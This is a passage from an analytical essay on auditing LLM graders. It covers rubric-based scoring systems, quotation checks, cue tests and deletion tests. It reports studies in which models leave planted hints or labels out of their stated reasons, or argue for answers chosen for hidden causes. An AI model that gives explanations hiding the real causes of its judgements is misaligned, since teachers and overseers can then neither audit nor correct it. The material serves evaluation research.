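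Relevance has been measured less directly. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) comes closest, comparing an LLM judge with human annotators on 664 rubric items. The judge had to decide whether a model's worked solution satisfied each item and which step the item concerned. It agreed with the annotators on 89.3% of the verdicts and, where both named a step, on 80.7% of the steps. Some of the disagreement about steps may be harmless, since two steps can bear on the same item. Still, a reviewer who trusts a verdict shouldn't assume that the judge has pointed to the right part of the solution.

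*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) tests whether software can make these judgements too. LLMs translated rubrics into programs that score a text without using a model, and the paper checked whether each program gave the better of two responses the higher score. On a benchmark of argument quality, the best program chose correctly 91% of the time, about the same as GPT-5.5 judging without a rubric. On medical answers, the best program was right 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance, while GPT-5.5 was right 64% of the time. The programs' figures are slightly inflated because each is the best of nine.

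The rules can be inspected, which is an advantage, but they often test for surface features. A program that looks for "conductor" would give C2 to a student who wrote that metal is a poor conductor and deny it to one who wrote that heat travels through metal faster. Dhole and colleagues acknowledge that such rules can miss valid wordings and that writers could learn to trigger them.

A better approach is to have software check that quotations exist and a model do the first reading. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), a study of search-augmented LLMs, graded their replies this way. Software handled everything it could decide mechanically, including whether each quotation appeared exactly in the archived web page. A model from a different family then looked for paraphrases. It had to support each finding with a quotation that the software could verify, and it could pass a reply but not fail one.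 Adverse findings and unverified quotations went to a person.

### RULERS, step by step

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a three-phase grader that checks quotations as part of scoring.

In the first, an LLM turns the human rubric into a fixed specification: the traits to score, a checklist for each trait, descriptions of the score levels and rules about evidence. For ASAP 2.0, a set of school essays scored from 1 to 6, the specification has four traits and 20 checklist items. The software locks the specification by computing a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and uses the same specification for every essay. Locking keeps the model from reinterpreting the rubric for each essay, but it also preserves any mistake in the specification.

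In the second phase, software splits the essay into numbered sentences and paragraphs. The model rates every checklist item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and returns evidence. The type of item determines what counts as evidence.

| Type of item | Example | Evidence the model must return |
|---|---|---|
| Local | States a clear position | A quotation from one sentence |
| Passage | Explains how evidence supports the position | A passage from one paragraph |
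| Whole text | Keeps an overall focus | A short diagnosis with representative quotations |
| Hard to ground | Is readable enough for the task | Lower confidence, or a flag for human review |

Software checks that each quotation occurs in the sentence or paragraph cited for it, then converts the ratings into trait scores. If a trait has five items rated 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the total is 6 out of a possible 10, or 0.6. On a scale from 1 to 6, the trait score is 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.

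The formula has no term for whether the quotations passed the check. Hong and colleagues list the number of invalid quotations among the signals that can reach the next phase, but the inputs in their worked example don't include it. As described, the check alerts an auditor to a bad quotation without cancelling the rating it was meant to support.

The third phase is calibration, which here means adjusting scores to match the human scale, though elsewhere in this subject the word refers to confidence. Software fits a regression on 200 human-scored essays to predict the human score from the trait scores and a few other signals. It then stretches or compresses the predictions so that their distribution matches that of the human scores, and applies the same adjustment to all later essays.

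Calibration makes the final score harder to trace. In the worked example, the trait scores are 4, 4, 3 and 3, and the final score is 4, matching the human score. The final score also depends on the model's confidence and the essay's length. Length isn't in the rubric, so a student who asked why an essay got a 4 couldn't find the whole answer in the checklist.

### How much the evidence contributes

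With GPT-4o, RULERS reached a QWK of 0.71 on ASAP 2.0, compared with 0.44 when the same model scored essays directly from the rubric. AutoSCORE's extraction method, which did well in most of its own tests, got 0.39. The gain was larger for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which went from 0.20 to 0.68.

RULERS didn't do best in every comparison. On SummHF, a set of summaries rated by people, CheckEval scored higher with both Llama models (0.26 to 0.21 with the 8B model). CheckEval turns the criteria into checklist questions but doesn't require verified quotations.

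None of the competing methods in that comparison had a calibration phase, so part of the gap is unrelated to evidence. Hong and colleagues ran two further tests with GPT-4o mini that help separate the causes. One applied the same calibration procedure to the other methods' final scores. The other kept the RULERS checklist but removed the quotations and the checks on them. The table gives QWK for both tests on DREsS, which contains essays by learners of English, and WebNLG, which contains short texts that software generated from data.

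| Method | ASAP 2.0 | SummHF | DREsS | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring, calibrated | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| CheckEval, calibrated | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| RULERS without evidence | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| RULERS | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

On ASAP 2.0, uncalibrated direct scoring with GPT-4o mini reached 0.46, which is 0.25 below RULERS. Calibrating the direct scores closes 0.08 of that gap, about a third. Removing the evidence step from RULERS lowers the score by only 0.02, about a tenth of the gap, and the standard error on that result is 0.04. The evidence step helped on all four sets, by between 0.02 and 0.05, so a small benefit is plausible, but no single difference is large enough to rule out noise.

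The largest part of the gain on the essays, about 0.14, is the difference between calibrated direct scoring and RULERS without evidence. The locked checklist may account for it, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the other methods calibrated a single final score, while RULERS calibrated several trait scores together with essay length and confidence. If human scores rise with length, as they often do for school essays, a regression that includes length has an advantage unrelated to the rubric. Calibrating the direct scores together with essay length would show how large that advantage is.

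Quotations can still be useful for checking a verdict, even if adding them is likely to do little for agreement with human markers. However, Hong and colleagues' measure of how well they serve this purpose is weak. They define auditability as the share of returned evidence that satisfies the verification rules, and for a quotation those rules require little more than that it exists in the right place.

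In the published RULERS example, a student argues that people should join a programme called the Seagoing Cowboys. One checklist item is whether the essay orders its reasons in a coherent progression. RULERS rated this item 1 and cited the opening of a paragraph, where the student announces "a few different reasons" for joining. That sentence doesn't contain any of the reasons, so it can't show how the student ordered them. It still passed verification, as did the other seven pieces of evidence in the example.

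### Separating observation, warrant and score

A grader can also ask the model to explain how the evidence leads to the score. In *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026) base their prompt on evidence-centred design, an approach to building tests that treats a score as the conclusion of an argument. The argument needs data (what the student did), a claim (the score) and a warrant (the rule that connects them).

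Their prompt makes the model fill in three fields in order. The first describes the features it observed, including missing features that matter. The second explains how the rubric connects those features to a score and, in borderline cases, why the neighbouring score fits less well. The third gives the score. Before finalising the score, the model must consider whether copying, length or spelling errors might account for what it observed.

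This layout makes a disagreement easier to locate. A teacher might accept that the spoon answer contains "The wood keeps its warmth" but reject the inference from that quotation to "not met", arguing that the student was describing how the wood feels. Given only the quotation and the verdict, the teacher would have to guess the reasoning between them.

Xiong and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to test the prompt on 1,500 stories by students in grades 6 to 8, scored from 0 to 4. They paired each version of the prompt with a conventional one. The figures are QWK with the human scores, first for the conventional prompt and then for the evidence-centred one.

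| Prompt | Grade 6 | Grade 7 | Grade 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.63 → 0.68 | 0.64 → 0.73 | 0.64 → 0.71 |
| Five scored examples | 0.70 → 0.81 | 0.69 → 0.85 | 0.71 → 0.89 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.50 → 0.65 | 0.52 → 0.62 | 0.55 → 0.67 |

The evidence-centred prompt did better than the conventional one in every comparison, and its best version came fairly close to the agreement between the two human raters (0.94 to 0.96). It's unclear which part of the prompt produced the gain. The version with examples used the same five stories as its conventional counterpart, but added a written analysis of how the evidence in each story led to its score. It also defined the skill, set out the grade-level expectations and warned against rewarding length. A conventional prompt with those warnings, or with the analyses alone, might have achieved much of the gain.

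Asking for reasoning without the evidence-centred structure gave the worst results, so extra writing before the score can't be the whole explanation. Adding examples raised QWK by 0.06 to 0.07 with the conventional prompt but by 0.12 to 0.18 with the evidence-centred one, which suggests that the worked analyses helped a lot.

Xiong and colleagues report how well the scores agree with human raters, but not whether the observations were accurate or the warrants sound. As with criterion scores, the model could still generate a result first and then write the rest to match.

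### When there is nothing to quote

Some verdicts rest on what a student left out, which no quotation can show. If the spoon answer had ended after its first sentence, C1 would still be "not met" on a strict reading, because the student never mentions that the spoons are equally warm. A prompt that requires a quotation anyway pushes the model to cite something irrelevant. The RULERS prompt does this to some extent, since it requires a fixed number of quotations for every trait, even when the essay barely attempts that trait, and tells the model to lower its confidence if the evidence is weak.

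It would be better to let the model output "no passage found" along with the feature it was checking for, as the evidence-centred prompt allows. One of that prompt's example analyses gives a story a score of 1 partly because the story contains no dialogue. The story is a single paragraph, so a teacher can confirm this in seconds.

In a long essay, it is much harder to confirm that something is missing than that it is there. One good quotation can establish that a student discussed a counterargument. To establish that the student didn't, someone has to read the whole essay, or at least search it for every way of making the point. The same applies to criteria that a student meets by avoiding something, such as "makes no unsupported claims". The model can list the violations it found, but an empty list may mean either that the essay has none or that the model missed them.

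This asymmetry is a reason to adopt the rule from *Retrieved but Not Read* that a model may pass work but not fail it. In marking, a verified and relevant quotation could be enough to accept "met" on a simple criterion, while "not met" with no quotation would go to the reviewer. The drawback is that a lenient model's mistakes in the student's favour would get less scrutiny.

Qualities of the whole text are hard to support with quotations for a different reason. Organisation depends on how paragraphs relate to each other, so a quotation from one paragraph can at best illustrate it. For overall focus, RULERS reported that an essay had an introduction, reasons and a conclusion but progressed in a formulaic way, and it quoted two stock phrases as examples. This is a reasonable use of quotation because the phrases illustrate the formula, though they don't show that the rest of the essay follows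 it.

An outline is more useful evidence. The RULERS scoring prompt requires a short summary of every paragraph and the number of its topic sentence. A teacher can compare such an outline with the essay to see where the order breaks down, which would take longer with any set of quotations.

### Selective quotation

A real, relevant and apparently sufficient quotation can still mislead if it omits the text around it. Suppose another student writes, "Both spoons are at room temperature. The metal one feels colder because it really is colder." The second sentence contradicts the first, but a model that cites only the first can return "met" for C1, and a teacher who looks only at the evidence map will agree. To judge whether the quotation supports the verdict, the teacher has to know what else the student wrote about the same point.

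Requiring evidence against the verdict as well as for it makes this harder to miss. The University of Zurich's prompt already asks for arguments on both sides of each rubric item. An evidence map could similarly include a column quoting the passage that counts most strongly against the verdict. The model may overlook that passage too, so a reviewer should occasionally read a whole piece of work without consulting the map.

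Selective quotation also affects criteria about frequency. RULERS gave the Seagoing Cowboys essay a 1 for control of grammar and spelling, citing the misspelling "oppurtunity". One misspelling can't show whether an essay has three errors or thirty, and the rubric's levels depend on how many there are. For such criteria, the model should list every error it finds, and code should count them.

### Literal matches and sound inference

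The hardest cases are answers that show understanding without using the expected words. Suppose a student answers the spoon question with "The metal steals your warmth before you notice." A teacher would accept this for C3 (heat leaves the hand), but the reader has to infer the match. A grader that looks for close wording may reject it and accept a weaker answer that repeats the rubric's vocabulary.

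Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) found both errors in a related task in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* Five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. An LLM judge scored the interpretations, and people rated a sample of 60.

In one case, the speaker said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and the interpretation was that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness to the source because it introduced information "not explicitly stated". In another case, the speaker said little more than "for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and the interpretation was that the speaker had described extensive experience as an educator. People gave it 2.22, and the judge gave it 5.

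Han and colleagues picked these cases for their large disagreements, so the cases don't show how often such disagreements happen. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, and it wasn't required to quote. It was instructed to look for unsupported information when judging faithfulness, which partly explains its literalism.

A quotation requirement could plausibly make literalism worse, since a verdict is easiest to support when the student's words resemble the criterion. It could also help by making the literalism visible. If the map shows "steals your warmth" beside "not met" for C3, a teacher will spot the mistake at once. The mistake is much harder to see if the model finds no similar wording and returns no passage. A developer can reduce the risk by giving several acceptable wordings for each criterion, including some that share no words with it, and by telling the model to quote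 the nearest passage even when it marks the criterion "not met".

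## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

Even a careful teacher can't tell whether a quotation produced the verdict by comparing the evidence map with the student's answer. Suppose one model returns "partly met" for C4 (the explanation is clear) because the spoon answer is short, then fills the evidence column with "The wood keeps its warmth". If another model returns the same verdict because that sentence is ambiguous, and quotes it as evidence, its row in the table will be identical to the first model's.

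Testing whether the stated reasons produced the verdict takes an experiment. In a cue test, researchers add or change a feature that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as a label identifying who wrote the answer, and see whether the verdict changes. In a deletion test, they remove the words the model cited and see whether the verdict stays the same.

### Why a convincing rationale proves little

A model generates text in order, so a justification that comes after the verdict cannot have caused it and can at best describe what did. This is a good argument for asking for reasons first, since they could then cause the verdict, but the order doesn't guarantee that they do.

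The best-known early evidence is an experiment by Turpin and colleagues from 2023. They arranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the right answer kept appearing in the same position, such as B. When this pattern pointed to a wrong answer, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose it anyway, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their step-by-step reasoning, the models never mentioned the pattern and argued for whichever answer they had picked.

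*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this experiment and its successors. In a 2025 study of reasoning models, researchers planted an answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation must disclose every critical cause of the answer, and that the answer must depend on the steps given. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying digits but left out the memorised patterns it had also used. They consider such an explanation incomplete but potentially useful once someone has validated it, whereas they consider reasoning that argues for a planted answer actively misleading.

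The problem persists in newer models. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings. When answers followed those preferences, they measured how often the reasoning recorded a decision to do so. Every model recorded it more often when the preference was in the user's message than when a software tool returned it, by 0.08 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap. A grader that fetches essays and student records through tools may therefore be harder to audit from its reasoning than one that receives everything in the prompt.

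Asking the model to explain its verdict afterwards is no safer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into three models' reasoning, such as one saying that Einstein should be left out of a list of great scientists. The targeted items appeared in over 99% of lists before the insertion and 7% to 44% after it, so the reasoning affected the answers. Yet when asked why an item was missing, the models gave the inserted reason in only 14% to 71% of cases if it was plausible, and 1% to 18% if it was absurdly hostile ("I hate human"). A teacher who asks an LLM grader to explain an earlier verdict may get a reason that the model has just made up.

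There is also favourable evidence. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted each model's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation of the first answer. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

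gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 5/20, or 25%. Gains across the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, helped less, so a model's own explanations contain information about how it decides. But for the larger models, about 6% to 9% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 let four men die rather than four women, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the genders, it intervened.

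An explanation is therefore uncertain evidence of how a model reached an individual verdict. A school also cannot simply look up how faithful its chosen model's explanations are. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

### Cue tests on LLM judges

The experiments above tested models answering questions. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLM judges, which is closer to grading. Each judge read two responses to the same prompt, picked the better one and gave a short reason. The researchers labelled one response as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then swapped the labels without changing the responses.

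On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first response 30 percentage points more often when that response carried the newer date, and never mentioned the date in its reasons. On creative writing, the gap for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the date either. A date is arguably relevant to a factual answer, but it's hard to see why it should make a story better.

Gemma 3 and Qwen3 did mention the date in 46% and 57% of their reasons on the factual questions, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On creative writing, they mentioned it 0% and 5% of the time. The study used only 100 pairs of each kind, and some labels had much smaller effects than the dates. For example, labelling one response as written by a human and the other as written by an LLM shifted GPT-4o's choices on factual questions by 6 points.

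Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have read too much into a judge's failure to mention a label, because any explanation in words compresses a large computation and will leave things out. In some models, more than half of the explanations that a cue test had flagged as unfaithful passed other faithfulness tests. When models were allowed to generate more text, they mentioned planted hints up to 90% of the time in some settings.

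This is a fair objection to calling the whole explanation false, since the stated reasons may also have contributed. It matters less for grading, because a teacher needs to know if a "top set" label raised a student's verdict, even if the justification was merely incomplete rather than false.

### Criteria and locked evidence under a cue test

Marioriyad and colleagues' test doesn't show whether a structured prompt helps. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) compared three ways of judging two summaries of the same document.

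- Direct verdict: the model says which summary is better, or that they tie, and briefly explains why.
- Criterion-guided reasoning: the model considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding.
- Locked evidence: the model first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations. It may not edit these notes afterwards. It then scores both summaries using only the notes, and the scores determine the verdict.

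(RULERS, the grader described earlier, locks the rubric. Here the model's notes on the particular texts are what is locked.)

In most of the experiments, one LLM wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither should win. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. The researchers then padded one summary with redundant text or made its tone more assertive. In other trials they labelled one summary as an LLM's work and the other as the output of older software that extracts sentences from the document.

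They measured both the absolute shift towards the cue and the share of movement towards it. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, a judge prefers summary A in 10, prefers B in 10 and calls the other 80 ties. After someone pads A, the judge prefers A in 20, prefers B in 11 and calls 69 ties. The absolute shift towards A is 10 points. Preferences for A rose by 10 and preferences for B by 1, a total of 11, so the share of movement towards the cue is 10/11, or 0.91. The share shows the direction of the movement but not its size.

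The table gives the range across five judge models. Shifts are in percentage points, and those for labels come from the paper's raw counts.

| Method | Padding: share | Padding: shift | Assertive tone: share | Assertive tone: shift | Labels: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0.35–0.70 | 4–11 | 0.35–0.65 | 4–11 | 29–49 |
| Criterion-guided | 0.90–0.97 | 9–14 | 0.90–0.96 | 8–14 | 55–71 |
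| Locked evidence | 0.00–0.18 | 0–2 | 0.00–0.15 | 0–2 | 0–1 |

By these measures, criterion-guided judges were the easiest to sway and locked-evidence judges the hardest. Padding a summary with redundant text helped it, even though conciseness was one of the four criteria. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone earns credit under criteria such as fluency, so naming the criteria may have given the model more ways to justify rewarding style.

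The absolute effects of style are much smaller than the shares make them look. Padding gained a summary at most 14 extra verdicts in 100. With locked evidence, the share is also a poor guide because it is a fraction of a very small shift. In the label test, the share reached 0.77 for one locked-evidence judge whose shift was only 1 point.

I would not conclude from this that criteria make judges worse.

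Without a cue, the direct judges never returned a tie, while the criterion-guided judges tied on 71% to 84% of pairs. If a judge that never ties starts to favour the padded summary, every verdict that changes must previously have favoured the other summary. The share would then be 1 unless some of those verdicts became ties, so a share of 0.35 to 0.70 implies that many did. A change from "the other is better" to "tie" also benefits the padded summary, but the formula doesn't count it as a benefit. Padding may therefore have swayed the direct judges about as much as the criterion-guided ones.

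The label results have a similar problem, because the judges may have reacted to the presence of labels rather than to what the labels said. Direct judges preferred the summary labelled as an LLM's in 75% to 100% of pairs, and criterion-guided judges did so in 66% to 92%. The criterion-guided judges shifted further when labels were added only because they had given so many ties without them. Swapping the labels should have reversed the preference, but it hardly changed the counts. The criterion-guided Gemma 2 chose the same summary 680 times out of 1,000 with the original labels and 683 times with the swapped ones.

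According to the paper, the criterion-guided judge writes notes and scores before its verdict. But the printed prompt lists the four criteria and tells the judge to give only a verdict followed by an explanation. If the judges received that prompt, the experiment tested the effect of listing criteria, and it provides little evidence about prompts that require a separate verdict on each one.

### How much locking the evidence achieves

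The result for locked evidence is more robust, because the absolute shifts were tiny for every cue. These judges may have shifted so little because they had few preferences to change. Before any cue, they called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties. But calling a pair a tie doesn't by itself prevent a shift, since labels turned most of the criterion-guided judges' ties into preferences.

A judge that always answered "tie" would also pass this test, because a tie was the right answer for near-identical paraphrases. But a grader has to tell good work from bad. Before relying on locked evidence, a developer would want to see that a judge using it resists cues and picks the better work when one piece is clearly better.

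The study is also limited because all five judges were small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they only compared pairs of summaries. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals and didn't repeat the runs with different random seeds. It is an open question whether locking helps a much larger model give criterion verdicts on essays.

The printed prompt tells the model to score from its notes alone, but it also contains both summaries and their labels, and nothing stops the model from using them. A developer could strengthen the lock by making a separate scoring call that receives only the rubric and the notes. The student's work could then affect the score only through the notes, so a teacher reading them would see everything about the work that reached the scoring call. AutoSCORE lacks this property because its scoring call also receives the original answer.

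With such a barrier, the scoring call can't consider anything missing from the notes. The barrier also can't keep a cue out of the notes. If padding leads the model to write "thorough and detailed", the padding will still raise the score.

### Deleting the sentences that the model cites

*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) applied the deletion test to transcripts of elementary mathematics lessons. Nine LLMs rated the quality of the teacher's feedback in 1,230 segments of up to 15 minutes, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each model then listed ten sentences as having most influenced its score. The researchers deleted these one at a time and had the model score the transcript again after each deletion.

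For comparison, they trained eight smaller language models, such as BERT, on experts' scores. For these models, they used a statistical method called SHAP to choose which sentences to delete. SHAP estimates each sentence's contribution to a score from how the score changes when different combinations of sentences are present.

The main measure is the average change per deletion. If s₀ is the original score and s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores after each deletion, it is

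[(s₀ − s₁) + (s₁ − s₂) + … + (s₉ − s₁₀)] / 10 = (s₀ − s₁₀) / 10

All the scores in between cancel, so the measure is the difference between the first and last scores divided by ten. Suppose the first deletion lowers a score from 5 to 3, the second raises it back to 5 and the rest don't change it. The average is 0, even though two deletions each moved the score by two points. Changes in different transcripts can also cancel.

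Influential sentences can raise or lower the score. Deleting an example of poor feedback should raise it, and the measure subtracts that increase from the drop caused by deleting good feedback. Averaging absolute changes would avoid this problem, but it would also count random fluctuation, so it would need a comparison with random deletions.

Bueno and colleagues deleted random sentences of similar length for six of the models. The table shows the average change per deletion.

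| Scoring model | Who or what chose the sentences | Chosen sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | the model itself | 0.0388 | −0.0036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | the model itself | 0.0174 | −0.0076 |
| Mistral Small | the model itself | 0.0033 | 0.0016 |
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.0329 | 0.0082 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.0219 | 0.0075 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.0049 | −0.0064 |

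Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP explanations are substantially more faithful than LLM rationales, which they consider unreliable, but their own measure supports this less strongly than they claim. The largest change came from deleting the features that Qwen3 235B itself picked, while random deletions hardly changed its score. The measure averaged about 0.017 for the nine LLMs and 0.018 for the eight trained models.

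Qwen's figure is still small in absolute terms. Ten deletions lowered its score by 0.388 points in total, equivalent to a net drop of one point in about 39 of every 100 transcripts.

Other details support the paper's conclusion. The trained models' scores varied much less between transcripts, so a change of a given size means more for them. BERT large's total change was 0.8 of the standard deviation of its scores, while Qwen's was 0.34. More than a third of Qwen's total came from the tenth deletion, which was supposedly the least influential, and after nine deletions BERT large's total was larger. Seventeen transcripts ran out of sentences, which may explain part of that jump. Deleting the sentence that SHAP ranked highest for a trained model also often caused a large immediate shift in an LLM's score, while deleting the LLMs' own first choices changed their average scores by no more than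 about 0.04 in either direction.

Qwen3 235B could apparently identify some of the sentences it relied on, but most of the LLMs showed little sign of doing so. The comparison with SHAP is inconclusive because the two methods mostly explained different scoring models.

The prompt may have put the LLMs at a disadvantage, because when a model listed its ten sentences, the prompt told it that an expert had given the score, although the score was the model's own. The model was therefore explaining why an expert might have chosen that score, which invites a plausible explanation rather than a faithful one. The scores were also poor. The best LLM missed the expert's score by 1.02 points on average and Qwen3 235B by 1.67, while giving every transcript the median score would have missed by 0.96. A deletion test can still show what a wrong score depended on.

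### Redundant evidence and proposed edits

An unchanged score doesn't prove that the deleted sentences were irrelevant. If a teacher asks thirty good questions in a lesson, deleting ten may leave enough evidence for the same score. Deletion can also make the transcript incoherent, and the score may change for that reason instead.

A harsher version removes all the relevant evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gave LLM judges 300 claims with evidence that people had collected for other claims, so the judges should have declined to decide. A 9-billion-parameter judge still reached a verdict on 43 claims and a 27-billion-parameter judge on 21. Most of these verdicts (33 and 17) matched what the same judge had decided with the right evidence. In those cases the judge didn't need the right evidence to reach its verdict, however relevant that evidence looked.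 It may have relied on its training or guessed.

The model can also propose the change itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to change its own classification, and then classified the edited text. If the classification changes, the model has correctly identified words that can alter its decision. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

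In one version, the model had to name the key reasons for its classification before editing the text. Its edits then more closely matched the passages that people had marked as important, but they changed the classification less often. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that asking for reasons made the explanations look better without making them more faithful. Their tasks were classifying film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, so the effect may differ in grading. Still, the result suggests that making an evidence map look more sensible does not necessarily make it more faithful.

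### Asking another model to judge the explanation

These tests require many extra calls. Asking a second LLM whether the explanation is good would take fewer, but the reply's usefulness depends heavily on how the question is put.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied explanations of denied requests in systems with exact rules, where software can work out every reason for a denial. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a denial. Gemma 4 12B explained only that the family's assets were too high. That was true, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be denied again because it owned a home.

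Three LLM judges each rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5. AUROC measures how well these ratings identify the explanations that would help the applicant. It is the chance that a randomly chosen helpful explanation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen unhelpful one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Are the reasons correct? | Would acting on them work? |
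|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5. Part of the problem is that a correct reason can still be incomplete, as in the housing case. But the ratings were also nearly useless for telling whether an explanation named a rule that had caused the denial (0.54 to 0.56). When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, two of the three judges did very well.

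The same problem arises in grading when an assignment misses two criteria and missing either one is enough to fail. Feedback that names only one is accurate, but a student who fixes only that one will still fail. A developer who uses an LLM to review feedback should therefore ask whether the grade would change if the student fixed exactly what the feedback names.

Arunkumar's study doesn't show that an LLM can detect unfaithful grading, because written rules determined the right answer in that study. If an LLM grader rewards length without mentioning it, there is no written rule that would expose this, and a second model reading the explanation can't see the cause any more than a teacher can.

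Other attempts to use LLMs for this purpose are also discouraging. *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether judges can distinguish reasoning that supports an answer from reasoning that only sounds plausible, found that the ranking of judges depends on the task. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), LLMs assessed whether passages from court documents justified a predicted outcome. Their agreement with a legal expert was mostly no better than fair, and even that estimate is unreliable because it is based on only 30 documents.

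### Both tests on the spoon answer

For the spoon answer, the deletion test is easiest to interpret on C2 (metal conducts heat faster). The model returned "met" and cited "Metal is a better conductor". Removing those words and tidying the grammar leaves "Metal takes heat from your hand quicker." If the verdict changes to "not met", the cited words were necessary for it in this answer. If it stays "met", the model may have inferred conduction from the rest of the sentence, as some teachers would.

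Changing the quoted words can separate these possibilities better than deleting them. If the answer now begins "Metal is a worse conductor but it takes heat from your hand quicker" and the model still returns "met" for C2, its verdict evidently doesn't depend on what the student said about conduction, so the quotation didn't show what caused the verdict.

C1 (both spoons are at the same temperature) needs a different test. The model returned "not met" and cited "The wood keeps its warmth." On a strict reading, the verdict should stay the same if that sentence is deleted, so an unchanged verdict wouldn't count against the model. The teacher can instead add the missing statement, "Both spoons are at the same temperature", while keeping the cited sentence. If C1 becomes "met", the omission produced the original verdict and the citation was misleading. If C1 stays "not met" but becomes "met"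 once the cited sentence is also deleted, the model was treating that sentence as evidence of the misconception, as the evidence map implied.

For a cue test, the teacher could add a line saying that the writer is in the top set, or begin the answer with "It is a proven fact that". Neither is relevant to the four criteria. If C4 rises from "partly met" to "met" and the new justification cites the clarity of the explanation, the justification has left out a cause of the change. Padding is harder to interpret as a cue for C4. Redundant sentences can make an explanation less clear, so a lower verdict would be reasonable and only a higher one would be suspicious.

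A single changed verdict could be due to chance, since a model may change its mark even when the work stays the same, as OpRaise's re-marking test showed. The teacher therefore needs to grade the original and altered versions several times each, and to repeat the test on many answers. If a cue raises the verdict on 10 of 100 answers and lowers it on 1, chance is an unlikely explanation. If raising and lowering were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur in about 1 in 85 tests. With 3 raised and 1 lowered, a split at least that uneven would occur more than half the time.

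A clear result of this kind shows that the cue affected the verdicts. A null result applies only to the cue tested, and a grader unaffected by "top set" may still reward length. Deleting the cited words can show that they affected the verdict, but not that nothing else did.

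## Forbidding numerical grades: what the ban removes and what it leaves

A hidden influence, such as essay length, can raise an overall mark as easily as it can raise a criterion verdict. A grade ban stops the model from giving the overall mark. In practice, "grade ban" covers at least four kinds of instruction, which leave very different amounts of judgement to the model.

| Version of the ban | What the model might return for the spoon answer | What sets the mark |
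|---|---|---|
| Comments only | "You explain conduction well, but your last sentence suggests that the wood is warmer." | The teacher |
| Level words | "Secure on conduction, developing on temperature." | The teacher, or a table that converts words to marks |
| Met or not met | C1 not met, C2 met, C3 met, C4 met | Code, using the teacher's weights |
| No judgement of level | "The answer doesn't mention the spoons' temperature. The closest passage is 'The wood keeps its warmth.'" | The teacher |

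A model restricted to comments can still call an explanation strong or weak. The strictest version of the ban forbids that too and allows the model to report only what is and isn't in the answer.

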